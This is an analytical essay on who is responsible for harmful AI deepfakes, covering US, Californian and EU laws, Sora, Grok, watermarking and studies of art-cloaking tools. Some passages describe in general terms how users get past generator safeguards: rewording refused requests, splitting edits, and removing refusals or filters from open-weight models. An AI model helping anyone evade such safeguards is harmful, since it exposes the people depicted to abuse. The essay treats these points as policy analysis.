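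JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the agency sent warning letters later that month to 12 "nudify" websites, which it did not publicly name. In its template for the letters, the FTC alleges potential violations, including the lack of a removal process, but says this is not a formal finding. Treating these sites as platforms gives the agency some power over businesses that exist to produce fake nude images. But the removal rules do not ban a service from generating them, so a site might be able to comply by adding a request form.

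The FTC depends heavily on victims to tell it when a platform fails to remove images. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which has instructions for people whose pictures were still online after two days. It also announced a December session on the Act for librarians in *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). Letters and public advice may prompt platforms to set up a process, but they don't show how often platforms meet the deadline.

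### California's AI Transparency Act

California has given platforms a different task, telling viewers where media came from. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the state's plan as labeling all generated content "fake" and much authentic content "real", and displaying the labels prominently online. The legislature passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024 with duties for developers, then added platforms and camera makers in 2025 through AB 853.

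The developers' duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that they at first applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their developers had to put a hidden disclosure in every picture, video and sound recording, and offer users a visible label. Less than two months later, the governor signed SB 1000, which took effect immediately. The text published by CalMatters (2026), a California news organization, removes the user threshold and the requirement to offer a visible label. The bill's author had argued that visible labels encourage people to assume that anything without one is authentic.

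The hidden disclosure must record the developer, the version of its system, the date and time, and whether the system created or altered the content. Developers must include it as far as is technically feasible and make it extremely difficult to remove. They must also provide a free tool that checks whether a file came from their generator. If these tools were the only way to check, a viewer who doubted a picture might have to try one after another. A platform can read every standard record as files arrive and show the result next to each post, which is a good practical argument for involving platforms.

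The platforms' duties begin on January 1, 2027. They apply to social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users, according to the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). A messaging service is covered only if users can send something to more than 100 people at once.

Another bill, AB 2713, rewrote the platforms' duties before they took effect, and the governor signed it on the same day as SB 1000. Under the final text on CalMatters (2026), a large platform must detect whether a file has provenance data. It must show users whether that data identifies the file as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a camera or other recording device. It must also name the generator or device and let users inspect the data. As far as technically feasible, it must not knowingly strip provenance data from files that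 people upload or download.

The ban on stripping manifests addresses the most common way they disappear. It also covers downloads, which matters because people often save a picture from one network and post it on another. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported AB 2713, argued that labels fail when content leaves the controlled environment where it was made.

The final wording is also easier for platforms to follow. AB 853 would have required an interface that "reliably indicates" that content was AI-generated, which could be read as requiring accurate detection. AB 2713 requires the platform only to report what the provenance data indicates, so the platform doesn't need a classifier, which would produce false alarms. But it also doesn't have to flag an unmarked fake, and it may ignore any provenance record that doesn't follow a widely adopted standard. Before SB 1000, a developer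 could have met its own duty with a mark that no platform had to read.

Supporters also hoped the law would protect people against fraud. In Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law*, a policy analyst welcomed AB 853 as scammers were finding new ways to cheat people with deepfakes. A label might warn someone about a fake celebrity endorsement on a social network if the scammer's generator marked it and the mark survived. It would not warn an employee who takes a phone call from a scammer using a copy of the chief executive's voice. The law also does not require platforms to remove anything, so the student depicted in the fake nude must still rely on the Take It Down Act.

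State and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Morgan Lewis notes that victims cannot sue under the Act. From January 2027, the Act will also forbid websites that offer generators for download from knowingly hosting any that lack the hidden disclosure. This gives the state some influence over open-weight models, but someone who runs one at home may still be able to turn the disclosure off. The images they post will then reach the platform with no record for it to display.

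## The case for duties on model developers

Supporters of duties on developers want to prevent fake nudes from being made, because by the time a platform can act on one, the victim's classmates may have seen it. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, helped lead its work on an EU ban on AI "nudification" systems. He said victims had too often been left to seek a remedy after finding such an image, but "now we are stopping it at source", according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). Belgium's government supported the ban as a way to ensure "ex-ante protection", meaning protection before the event, in comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026).

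A safeguard that a developer builds into its generator also applies to every user, so it protects everyone whose photographs those users might upload.

Developers also know the most about their own systems. They choose the training data and can test the systems with thousands of harmful requests before release. If they run the systems themselves, they see each user request.

Fairness is another argument for placing duties on developers. A company that sells subscriptions to an image generator earns money from its users, including those who misuse it. A student whose photograph is misused earns nothing, so it seems wrong to leave her with the burden of preventing misuse.

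These arguments apply best to a company that runs a generator and charges for it. A university group that gives away an open-weight model makes no money from each picture and cannot control the copies. Acting early also has a drawback, because the developer has to decide before anyone has done any harm and will sometimes refuse people with harmless intentions.

### What developers can check

Suppose the classmate uploads the student's graduation photograph to a commercial generator and asks for a nude version. The company had its first chance to prevent this when it assembled its training data. Developers can use a classifier to find and discard pictures that show nudity, so that the model never learns to draw naked bodies well. Stability AI filtered much of the nudity out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, and some users complained that the new version was worse at drawing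 people.

Filtering training data doesn't depend on recognizing a bad request, and its effects remain in the model after people download it. But the developer has to choose which pictures to remove without knowing how people will use the model. A model can produce a fake photograph of a politician shaking hands with a criminal using only what it learned from pictures a filter would keep. Models also combine things they learned separately, so one trained on adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce child sexual abuse material even if its training data contained none. And anyone who has the model's parameters can train it further on a small collection of nudes, much as a stranger adapted Stable Diffusion to Hollie Mengert's illustrations.

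The developer's next chance to prevent misuse comes when the user makes a request. The developer may have trained the model to decline certain requests, or a separate program may read each one first and decide whether to block it. Either safeguard can catch an instruction to undress the woman in a photograph, but neither can check what the user says about himself or about her, and a claim such as "This is my own picture" may well be true. A misuser can also avoid the words that a filter looks for, or split the task into several edits that each seem harmless.

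The company learns more if it examines the photograph as well. Software can detect a realistic face, estimate whether it belongs to a child, compare the file with hashes of known abuse material and recognize some celebrities. But the company would need a facial recognition database of ordinary people to identify an unknown student, and such a database would threaten their privacy. Even if the company knew her name, it still wouldn't know whether she had agreed. A cautious company can refuse to edit any photograph of a real person, but it would then turn away a man who wants to restore a picture of his grandmother.

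The developer runs a classifier on the finished picture before the user receives it. This catches some of what the earlier checks miss, because an innocent-sounding request can still produce a nude. The developer can also compare the face in the output with the one in the upload. Fraud is harder to catch this way, because a recording of a chief executive asking for a payment contains nothing improper in itself. Whether it does harm depends on who receives it and what that person believes, and the developer doesn't know either of those things.

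A developer could ask for consent instead of guessing at it, by blocking real people's likenesses by default and unlocking one only after that person has recorded a short video of themselves. This would give some protection even to people who have never heard of the service, without their having to do anything. The video is decent evidence that the person took part, but not that they did so freely, and a good enough fake might pass the check. The developer also has to recognize when a request involves someone who hasn't registered, which is easy with a film star but hard with a student whom the user describes in words.

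After generating a picture, the service can attach a manifest or embed a watermark. Either can show a platform that the picture is synthetic, but not whether the person in it consented.

A company that keeps records of its users can also look for signs of misuse in their behavior over time. One request for a swimsuit picture means little, but an account that uploads photographs of 40 different women in an evening is more suspicious, as is one that rewords a refused request until it succeeds. The company can close such an account or report it. But it can't track a picture that the user has saved, and a banned user may return under another name. Keeping these records also takes away some of honest users' privacy.

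Most of these measures stop working when a developer publishes a model's parameters. Filtering the training data still limits what the model can draw, and trained refusals remain until somebody retrains the model to remove them. But the checks on requests, uploads and outputs are usually separate programs that a home user can leave out, and the developer has no user account to monitor. Testing can show how well safeguards hold up on commercial services.

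### Sora and the question of who has to ask

OpenAI's video generator Sora shows how a developer can move the burden by changing a default. OpenAI released the second version with a social app on September 30, 2025, and set different rules for real people and fictional characters.

For living people, the rule was opt-in. A user who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip of her face and voice, chose who else could use her likeness, and could later withdraw permission or delete videos that showed her. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI told studios and talent agencies they would have to opt out of the use of copyrighted characters. Under an opt-out rule, a studio has to find out about the service, object, and check whether the objection worked, and an independent illustrator has to do the same without a legal department.

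Users soon filled the app with famous cartoon characters. On October 3, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that the company would give rights-holders more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for people. Charles Rivkin, the head of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large film studios, replied that preventing infringement on Sora was OpenAI's responsibility, not the rights-holders'.

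The opt-in rule for people's likenesses had gaps too. The actor Bryan Cranston had not opted in, but users generated videos with his face and voice. Later in October, OpenAI said in a joint statement with him and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA that it had strengthened its safeguards. The rule also didn't cover the dead. After users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI blocked his likeness at his estate's request and let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask to opt out.

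In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora, though not the faces or voices of its actors. A developer that needs permission has a reason to pay for it, and many of the artists who use Glaze had wanted to be paid. The deal ended when OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora. Sora's consent rules had lasted about six months and had never applied to any other developer.

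### The EU's ban on nudification systems

A law can bind every developer that serves a market. In January 2026, the European Commission began considering a ban on AI-generated sexual images after an outcry over sexualized pictures of women and children that users had made with Grok (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says*). Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on May 7. The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since December 2, 2026.

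*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) bans any AI system that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

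Developers, whom EU law calls providers, can break these rules in two ways. One is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, as a nudification app does. The other can affect any general image generator. Its developer breaks the law if two things are true:

- The banned material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification.
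- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that the developer observes or learns of from reports.

One freak result therefore doesn't make a generator illegal. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from an international network of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, stresses that the law is not a blanket ban on image generators, but also points out that it extends responsibility beyond the people who make and share this material to the companies that supply the systems.

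The ban on intimate images is narrower than its popular name suggests. It doesn't cover cartoons, or realistic pictures of partly nude people whose intimate parts are not visible. It would apparently allow a generator that puts a classmate in a bikini without her consent, although such requests were a large part of the complaint about Grok. The ban also doesn't cover fraud, political fakes or style mimicry.

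The law also largely leaves out the classmate. It prohibits "deployers" from using a system to make banned material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. He would have to be held responsible under criminal law instead. Britain, outside the EU, has used criminal law against the suppliers as well. In October 2026 the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on new offences covering nudification tools.

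The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Most companies face the higher figure, but small and medium-sized ones face the lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, while a nudification site that takes in €1 million a year could be fined at most €70,000. The lower cap protects start-ups that make honest mistakes from large fines, but it also makes the fine a weak deterrent for small businesses that exist to produce fake nudes. Losing access to European customers probably matters more to them.

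National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading. So the EU hasn't left protection entirely to developers, and it could hardly do so when the operator of a nudification site may be anonymous or abroad.

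### What counts as "reasonable and adequate"

A developer that could lose 7% of its turnover will want to know in advance what the law expects. But the ban's operative text doesn't define "reasonable" or "adequate", so a company can spend heavily on safeguards and not know whether it did enough until a regulator or judge decides. Arkansas' law on image generators, which uses the phrase "reasonable safeguards", has the same problem.

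The regulation's recitals give a partial answer. These introductory notes are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the law. The relevant recital lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. A developer can choose among these. The final text is more flexible than Euronews (2026) described after the May deal, when it reported that companies would have to build permanent safety blocks into their core software.

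Under the recital, whether measures are reasonable depends on the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of banned output. A developer therefore can't defend a weak filter merely by showing that its competitors' filters are equally weak. "Demonstrably" also implies that the developer should test its safeguards and keep the results. But the recital gives no figure for "sufficiently", so a developer whose filter stops 98% of a million attempts can't tell from it whether the 20,000 that succeed are acceptable.

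A developer that tests whether its model can produce child sexual abuse material may produce some in the process, which raises a legal difficulty. The regulation exempts activities for which national law recognizes a "without right" defense, and according to a recital, these can include testing a system for compliance.

Under the recital, a developer may offer a system meant for making intimate pictures, but it should have a reliable way to collect and later prove the consent of the person shown. This is close to Sora's opt-in rule for living people.

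The wording matters most for open-weight models. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from its bans. Under the recital, developers should anticipate ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification, and corrective measures should be reasonable given how the developer released the system. A developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded, so it presumably doesn't have to try. But a user could download one of the tens of thousands of adapted models that Ding and colleagues counted and start making nudes within minutes. Anyone who published an adapted version for that purpose would be offering a banned system. Neither the article nor the recital settles whether the original developer is also responsible when a modification takes significant technical work to make but almost none to use.

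On December 2, the day the bans took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines on them. It is accepting comments until January 8, 2027, so developers have to obey the bans for at least five weeks before the guidelines are final.

One good reason to keep the standard somewhat open is that a fixed list of safeguards would soon go out of date, and a company could comply with every item while its generator went on producing nudes. EU legislators also relied on the word "reasonable" to defend the ban against the charge that it restricts free expression and the freedom to run a business. They argued that the ban is proportionate partly because developers of general systems need only take reasonable and adequate measures. Still, a vague standard is harder on small developers, which can't pay for lawyers and repeated testing as easily as large companies can. A small developer may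 drop a lawful feature, such as editing photographs of people, because it can't tell whether its precautions would pass.

### The duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) of the AI Act also requires developers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output "in a machine-readable format" so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. Developers don't have to mark the results of standard editing assistance or of changes that leave the original substantially the same.

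The duty began on August 2, 2026, for new systems. Developers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2. The Commission had proposed giving them until February 2027, but Parliament and the member states chose the earlier date, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with a lower cap for smaller companies.

"Technically feasible" is almost as open to argument as "reasonable and adequate". In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on this duty and the Act's other transparency rules. These non-binding guidelines were its first interpretation of the whole article, according to the law firm Covington (2026). A separate code of practice is narrower and covers marking and labeling. Under its drafts, developers would combine signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, in case a file loses one of them.

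The European duty covers more kinds of output than California's law but sets fewer requirements for what a mark must contain. Article 50(2) requires only that software can recognize the output as artificial, so a European mark may be less useful for tracing a file's origin.

Neither law's marks help the student much. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing fake nudes afterwards or being transparent about them "is not nearly enough".

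The European duty also covers text, where a watermark has to be in the choice of words and paraphrasing can destroy it. People also object most strongly to marking text, because much of what they write with AI's help neither deceives nor harms anyone.

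## The case for holding the person who misuses the tool responsible

A duty to mark all AI output affects many people who have done nothing wrong. Some critics of such duties would leave toolmakers and platforms alone and punish only people who use the tools to hurt or deceive others.

Their moral argument is that the classmate who asked for a nude picture of the student knew who she was, knew she hadn't agreed, and went ahead anyway. The developer and the platform knew none of this for certain. Most people would blame him more than they would blame a company whose product he used, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to make a supplier pay for a customer's deliberate wrongdoing.

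Punishing the misuser also leaves other people free to use the tool. If a generator blocks all edits to photographs of real people, a man can't use it to restore a picture of his grandmother, but a penalty for harmful use doesn't affect him. American law has protected the makers of general tools on similar grounds. In 1984 the Supreme Court declined to hold Sony liable for copyright infringement by people who owned its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses.

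This defense works well for an open-weight model that thousands of people use for ordinary pictures, but badly for a "nudify" website, which has hardly any lawful use. Sony also never saw what its customers recorded, whereas a company that runs a generator receives every request and makes every picture itself.

Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, took the position in January 2026 that only users who misuse Grok are responsible, as governments pressed X over sexual images users had made with it. Lacsina reports in *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable — but regulators aren’t convinced* that Musk said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal material would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X added that it would permanently ban violators and cooperate with the police. Critics replied that blaming users does not release a company from its duty to design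 a safer system.

Musk's comparison is fair to the user, who is no less guilty because software made the image, but it is less convincing as a defense of the company. Someone who uploads a fake to X supplies the finished picture, while someone who prompts Grok supplies only a photograph and an instruction, and the company's own system produces the fake. A photographer who took an illegal picture at a client's request would still be to blame for taking it.

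### What the NO FAKES Act would do

The NO FAKES Act, a US Senate bill, would let people sue those who misuse their voice or face, but it would also give platforms duties that civil-liberties groups oppose. Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced it in May 2026 with 15 co-sponsors from both parties. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, is one of its main advocates.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as the Judiciary Committee reported it in June, would give every individual the right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A digital replica is a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as that individual. The right would be a form of property that a living person could license for up to 10 years at a time but not sell. Heirs would hold it for 10 years after the person's death, and for up to 70 if they kept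 authorizing public uses.

The bill would let the person depicted sue anyone who knowingly made an unauthorized replica available to the public. It would not cover making one in private, so, like the Take It Down Act, it does not apply to the maker in Öhman's thought experiment. Disclosing that AI produced the replica would not be a defense.

The bill treats toolmakers much as the misuser-only view recommends. A developer would be liable for a product only if one of these things were true:

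- Its primary purpose is to make unauthorized replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals".
- It has little other commercial use.
- Its supplier markets it for that purpose.

The supplier of a general image generator would normally be safe from liability. Even the supplier of a nudification app might be, since the app works on any woman's photograph and the supplier could argue that it was not designed to copy anyone in particular.

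The bill would require more of platforms, which would have to take a replica down as soon as feasible after receiving a valid notice. A site built mainly around user uploads would also have to remove later uploads with the same digital fingerprint. The bill would create no other duty to monitor what users post.

A successful plaintiff could recover her actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the replica, or the following sums if they were higher:

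- From an individual, $5,000 per work
- From a platform that had tried in good faith to meet its duties, $25,000 per work
- From a platform that had not, $5,000 for each copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work

A careless platform could therefore owe 150 times as much as the person who posted the fake. Someone who thinks the misuser alone should be held responsible will object that the larger penalty falls on the wrong party. The sponsors could reply that a platform can spread one fake to millions of people and that few individuals could pay $750,000.

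The committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18. Senators Alex Padilla, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt noted concerns, mostly about free speech, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). TikTok and YouTube supported the bill, while the technology trade group NetChoice opposed it.

On September 30, Cruz alone blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

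### Why platforms might remove lawful satire

The bill excludes replicas that serve the public interest as genuine satire, parody, criticism, commentary or scholarship, unless they show sexually explicit conduct. It also has exclusions for news reports and documentaries. But a platform has to decide quickly whether a video qualifies, and it has far more to lose by leaving the video up than by taking it down.

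Suppose a platform receives a notice about a mocking video of a senator and thinks there is a 5% chance that a court would find the video unlawful. If it leaves the video up and loses in court, it owes at least $25,000, so the expected cost of leaving it up is at least $1,250. Few videos earn a platform that much. The bill reduces damages for a platform that reasonably believed a video was not a digital replica, but that would not obviously help one that knew the video was a replica and mistook it for satire.

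NetChoice's Amy Bos told Roll Call that the bill gives platforms "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, also opposes the bill. Writing for the group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that it would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

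The sponsors say they have already addressed the speech concerns. Coons called the bill a "real compromise" after long talks with those affected. The 2026 version lets people contest a removal through a counter-notice, which the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn says is meant "to better protect Americans’ free speech rights" (*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*). Someone who knowingly misdescribes a video in a removal notice, or sends one without considering in good faith whether the video is satire, would owe at least $25,000.

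The counter-notice is much harder to use than the complaint. A complainant can sign electronically, but the person who posted the video has to sign on paper in front of a notary, give an address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. A platform that intends to restore the video must send those details to the complainant, so an anonymous satirist would have to reveal her identity to the politician she mocked.

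Even then, the platform may choose not to restore the video. If it does restore it, it must wait at least 14 days. A satirist whose video came down on October 25, 2026, could not have gotten it back under these rules before November 8, five days after the midterm elections.

The bill is not in force, so the loss of lawful speech is a prediction, though one that follows from the penalties. The sponsors could address much of this problem by requiring platforms to restore contested videos promptly. They could do so while keeping the removal duty, so over-removal is a better argument against this draft than against all duties on platforms.

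### Court rulings on state deepfake laws

Federal judges have struck down several state laws on political deepfakes. California's AB 2839 restricted deceptive election media and let recipients sue. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suspended the law in October 2024 and struck it down permanently in August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The plaintiffs included Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, and the Babylon Bee, a satirical news site.

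Mendez found that the law discriminated in three ways. It applied only to certain topics, such as candidates and voting machines. It punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, which favored one viewpoint over another. And it treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than other speakers.

A law like AB 2839 has to pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections but found that the state could have protected it with less restriction. He also found the law too vague. He rejected California's comparison to defamation and fraud laws because AB 2839 required neither actual injury nor proof that anybody had relied on the fake. The law exempted satire if it carried a label.

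In an earlier order in *Kohls v. Bonta*, the court favored answering false political speech with more speech. In the final ruling, Judge Mendez conceded that deepfakes arguably pose significant risks to elections, but wrote that the problem "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

California's AB 2655 put duties on platforms instead, and X was among those who challenged it. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law because it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. Judge Mendez did not rule on the free-speech arguments. He said platforms like X "don’t have anything to do with these videos", according to The Daily Signal's *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally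 Altered Videos*.

The NO FAKES Act's sponsors have avoided this obstacle by classing the new right as intellectual property, since Section 230 makes an exception for intellectual property law.

In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down the state's Act 191 in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*. The law made it a crime, during election season, to recklessly distribute realistic fakes that might harm a candidate or change how people voted. A fake was lawful if it carried a disclaimer, but on a picture the disclaimer had to be at least as large as any other text. One plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI image of Hawaii's governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". She chose not to post it rather than add the disclaimer.

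Park found that the law discriminated by content and speaker and restricted protected political speech (The Washington Times, 2026). *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) called her decision an important victory for satire. A federal court ruled in September 2026 that Montana's law also infringed on political speech, though the ruling was narrow (Mills, 2026, *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation*).

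These rulings support the misuser-only view less than they might seem to. Only the AB 2655 ruling depended on the difference between a platform and its users. Hawaii's law was aimed almost entirely at the people who distributed the fakes, since it exempted platforms and AI developers unless they knew the material was deceptive and meant it to deceive residents. That law still failed in court. American governments have limited power to punish political falsehoods, whether they pursue users, platforms or developers. The rulings offer little guidance on sexual images or fraud, which usually involve an identifiable victim and no political message.

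### Anthropic's text watermark

Critics also say that duties on developers burden honest users. In August 2026 they pointed to Anthropic, which had begun to watermark text from its chatbot Claude to comply with the EU's marking duty. Many users were angry about the change.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from several likely candidates. The developer can use a secret key to make some candidates slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but software with the key can count how often the text contains the favored choices.

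In an invented example, the key favors half the candidate words at each step. Ordinary text would contain about 50% favored words, and watermarked text might contain 60%. In a 20-word message, that is 10 favored words versus 12, which could easily be chance. In a 1,000-word essay, it is 500 versus 600, and ordinary text would almost never reach 600 by chance. Watermarks are therefore weak in short texts, and also in software code, where few words are interchangeable.

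In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter.*, Mike Masnick (2026), who runs the technology blog Techdirt, thinks people were right to be upset but chose the wrong target. He blames the EU's law and argues that it will place the heaviest burden on people who use AI properly. A watermark can show only that somebody used AI, not how. A writer who asked Claude to check her grammar could be accused of cheating, just like a student who asked it for a whole essay.

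EU guidance does not require developers to mark text that a model only corrected or translated, but Anthropic marked that text too. Masnick accepts that separating it from generated text would be complicated. He is less persuaded by the company's statement that it had no "durable" way to limit the watermark to European users, since websites often restrict features by country.

Masnick also says that deepfakes have not become much of a problem and that most AI-altered content has been "rightly called out as such". This may be true of election fakes, but it overlooks sexual images, which do harm even when everybody knows they are fake. His argument about watermarking text does not depend on this claim. A scammer can paraphrase a watermarked email or write it with a model that has no watermark, but an honest writer has no reason to do either, so the watermark is most likely to remain on the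 honest writer's work. However, Masnick only predicts unfair accusations, and watermarks on pictures are easier to defend because they can help viewers recognize fakes.

### When the misuser is hard to punish

People who misuse AI can be held responsible only if someone can identify them. The NO FAKES Act would let a victim ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify whoever posted the digital replica. The clerk would have to issue it if the paperwork was in order, without a judge first considering whether the complaint was sound. That would help a student whose classmate used an ordinary account, but it would also help a politician who wanted to unmask a critic.

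The platform would have to disclose only what it knew, and it might know very little about someone who hid his connection and made the picture at home with an open-weight model. To catch more of these people, governments could require platforms and developers to verify users' identities and record what they do. Innocent users would then bear a burden after all, because they would lose their privacy.

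Misusers abroad are hard to hold responsible even when the authorities know their names. American prosecutors have named three men in the $129 million fraud case but still have to extradite them. A private victim cannot extradite anyone, and a foreign court may not enforce her American judgment. The platform that carried the picture often has offices and money that her own country's courts can reach.

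Many people who make sexual deepfakes are children. About 80% of the people caught over sexual deepfakes in South Korea in 2024 were teenagers, according to the national police, and the country does not criminally punish children under 14. The moral case for blaming only the misuser depends on him having made a free and informed choice. A 13-year-old who uses an app that advertises nude pictures of classmates has made a less free and informed choice than the adults who built and advertised it. Schools and courts can still hold him to account, but they have reason to be lenient, and leniency does not help the victim.

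Suing costs money that many victims don't have. The NO FAKES Act would require a losing defendant to pay the victim's reasonable legal fees, which might persuade a lawyer to take her case without payment in advance. But a lawyer who wins $5,000 and fees from a teenager with no savings may collect neither. Prosecution costs the victim nothing in legal fees, but she can't make a prosecutor bring charges. She doesn't need a lawyer to ask the platform to take the picture down, and she doesn't need to know who posted it.

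## Whether cloaking works and who uses it

Like a takedown request, a cloak works without anybody identifying the misuser. It can protect an artist from a stranger, but only if she applies it before he copies the picture and the cloak still works when he trains a model. Researchers have tested cloaks repeatedly since 2023 and have mostly found ways to defeat them. The number of people who use them is harder to establish.

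### The 2024 user study

In the Chicago team's own tests, artists judged Glaze successful about 93% of the time. Hönig, Rando and colleagues independently tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They took 18 pictures by each of 10 artists, five historical and five living, and cloaked them all. This gave the tools a better chance of working than usual, because few working artists have cloaked everything they ever posted.

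The team then adapted Stable Diffusion to the cloaked pictures, either as they were or after trying one of four ways to remove the cloak. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw each imitation next to one from a model trained on the same artist's uncloaked work. They chose the better-looking image or, in a separate round, the one closer to the artist's style.

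A tool's score was the share of choices that went to the imitation made from cloaked art. A score near 0% would mean the cloak worked perfectly, and 50% would mean it had no effect. Against the most effective of the four removal methods, the median score was above 40% for all three tools. A copier who tried all four methods on Glaze and kept the best result reached roughly 50% for most artists, although this slightly overstates the copier's success because the model trained on uncloaked art got only one attempt.

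Glaze also did badly when nobody tried to remove it. Raters chose the imitation made from glazed art about 30% of the time, while Hönig and colleagues calculated from the Chicago team's published results that the figure should have been 10% at most. They attributed the gap to small differences in the software and settings used to adapt the model. An artist can't know which settings a copier will use, so a cloak that depends on them can fail even if the copier isn't trying to defeat it.

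Protection also varied a lot between artists, and the tools give artists no way to check how vulnerable they are. Living artists fared no better than famous dead ones, with scores of 43.5% and 42.2% respectively under the best removal method. The Chicago team had criticized an earlier attack on Glaze partly because it did poorly on artists whose work the model didn't already know.

The raters were not artists, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' limits. This may not matter much for lost commissions, since many clients are not artists either. But an artist who objects to any recognizable imitation would care more about her own judgment than a non-artist's.

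### What happens to Glaze 2.1 on a social network

The Chicago team responded by releasing Glaze 2.1. *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness* (Nasyrov, Bach and Laube, 2025) tested whether the cloaks survive the ordinary processing that social networks apply to uploads. According to the Glaze website, compressing or resizing a picture doesn't break the cloak.

Nasyrov and colleagues cloaked 20 works each by Van Gogh, Dürer, Rousseau and Mucha at the strongest setting and adapted a separate model to each version of the pictures. Ninety people, recruited without regard to artistic expertise, looked at nine originals by each painter and then chose the imitations that best represented his style.

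| Pictures the model learned from | How often people selected the imitations |
|---|---|
| Not cloaked | 57.4% |
| Cloaked, then left alone | 26.5% |
| Cloaked, then compressed | 45.5% |
| Cloaked, then reduced in size | 42.8% |

Glaze 2.1 cut the selection rate by more than half when glazed pictures reached the copier unaltered. But compression alone undid about three-fifths of that effect, and many networks compress pictures automatically. An artist who uses Glaze correctly may therefore lose much of her protection when she posts her work, even if neither the website nor the copier intends it.

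The exact numbers deserve some caution because each painter had only three imitations per condition, and when a model's results were inconsistent, the team generated up to 25 pictures per prompt and kept the best three. A patient copier would do the same, but the figures don't show what a typical attempt produces. The four painters are also famous, and the Glaze team warns that its tool does little or nothing for styles a model has already learned, such as Van Gogh's. Nasyrov and colleagues chose historical painters because Hönig and colleagues had found no significant difference between historical and living artists.

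### LightShed and the detection of poisoned pictures

Nightshade, the Chicago team's poisoning tool, has to work against a different kind of opponent, a company that trains a general model on hundreds of millions of pictures and can screen them all with software. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that recognizes protected pictures and removes the protection. In tests, the program detected 99.98% of the Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. It also worked against Glaze and several other tools.

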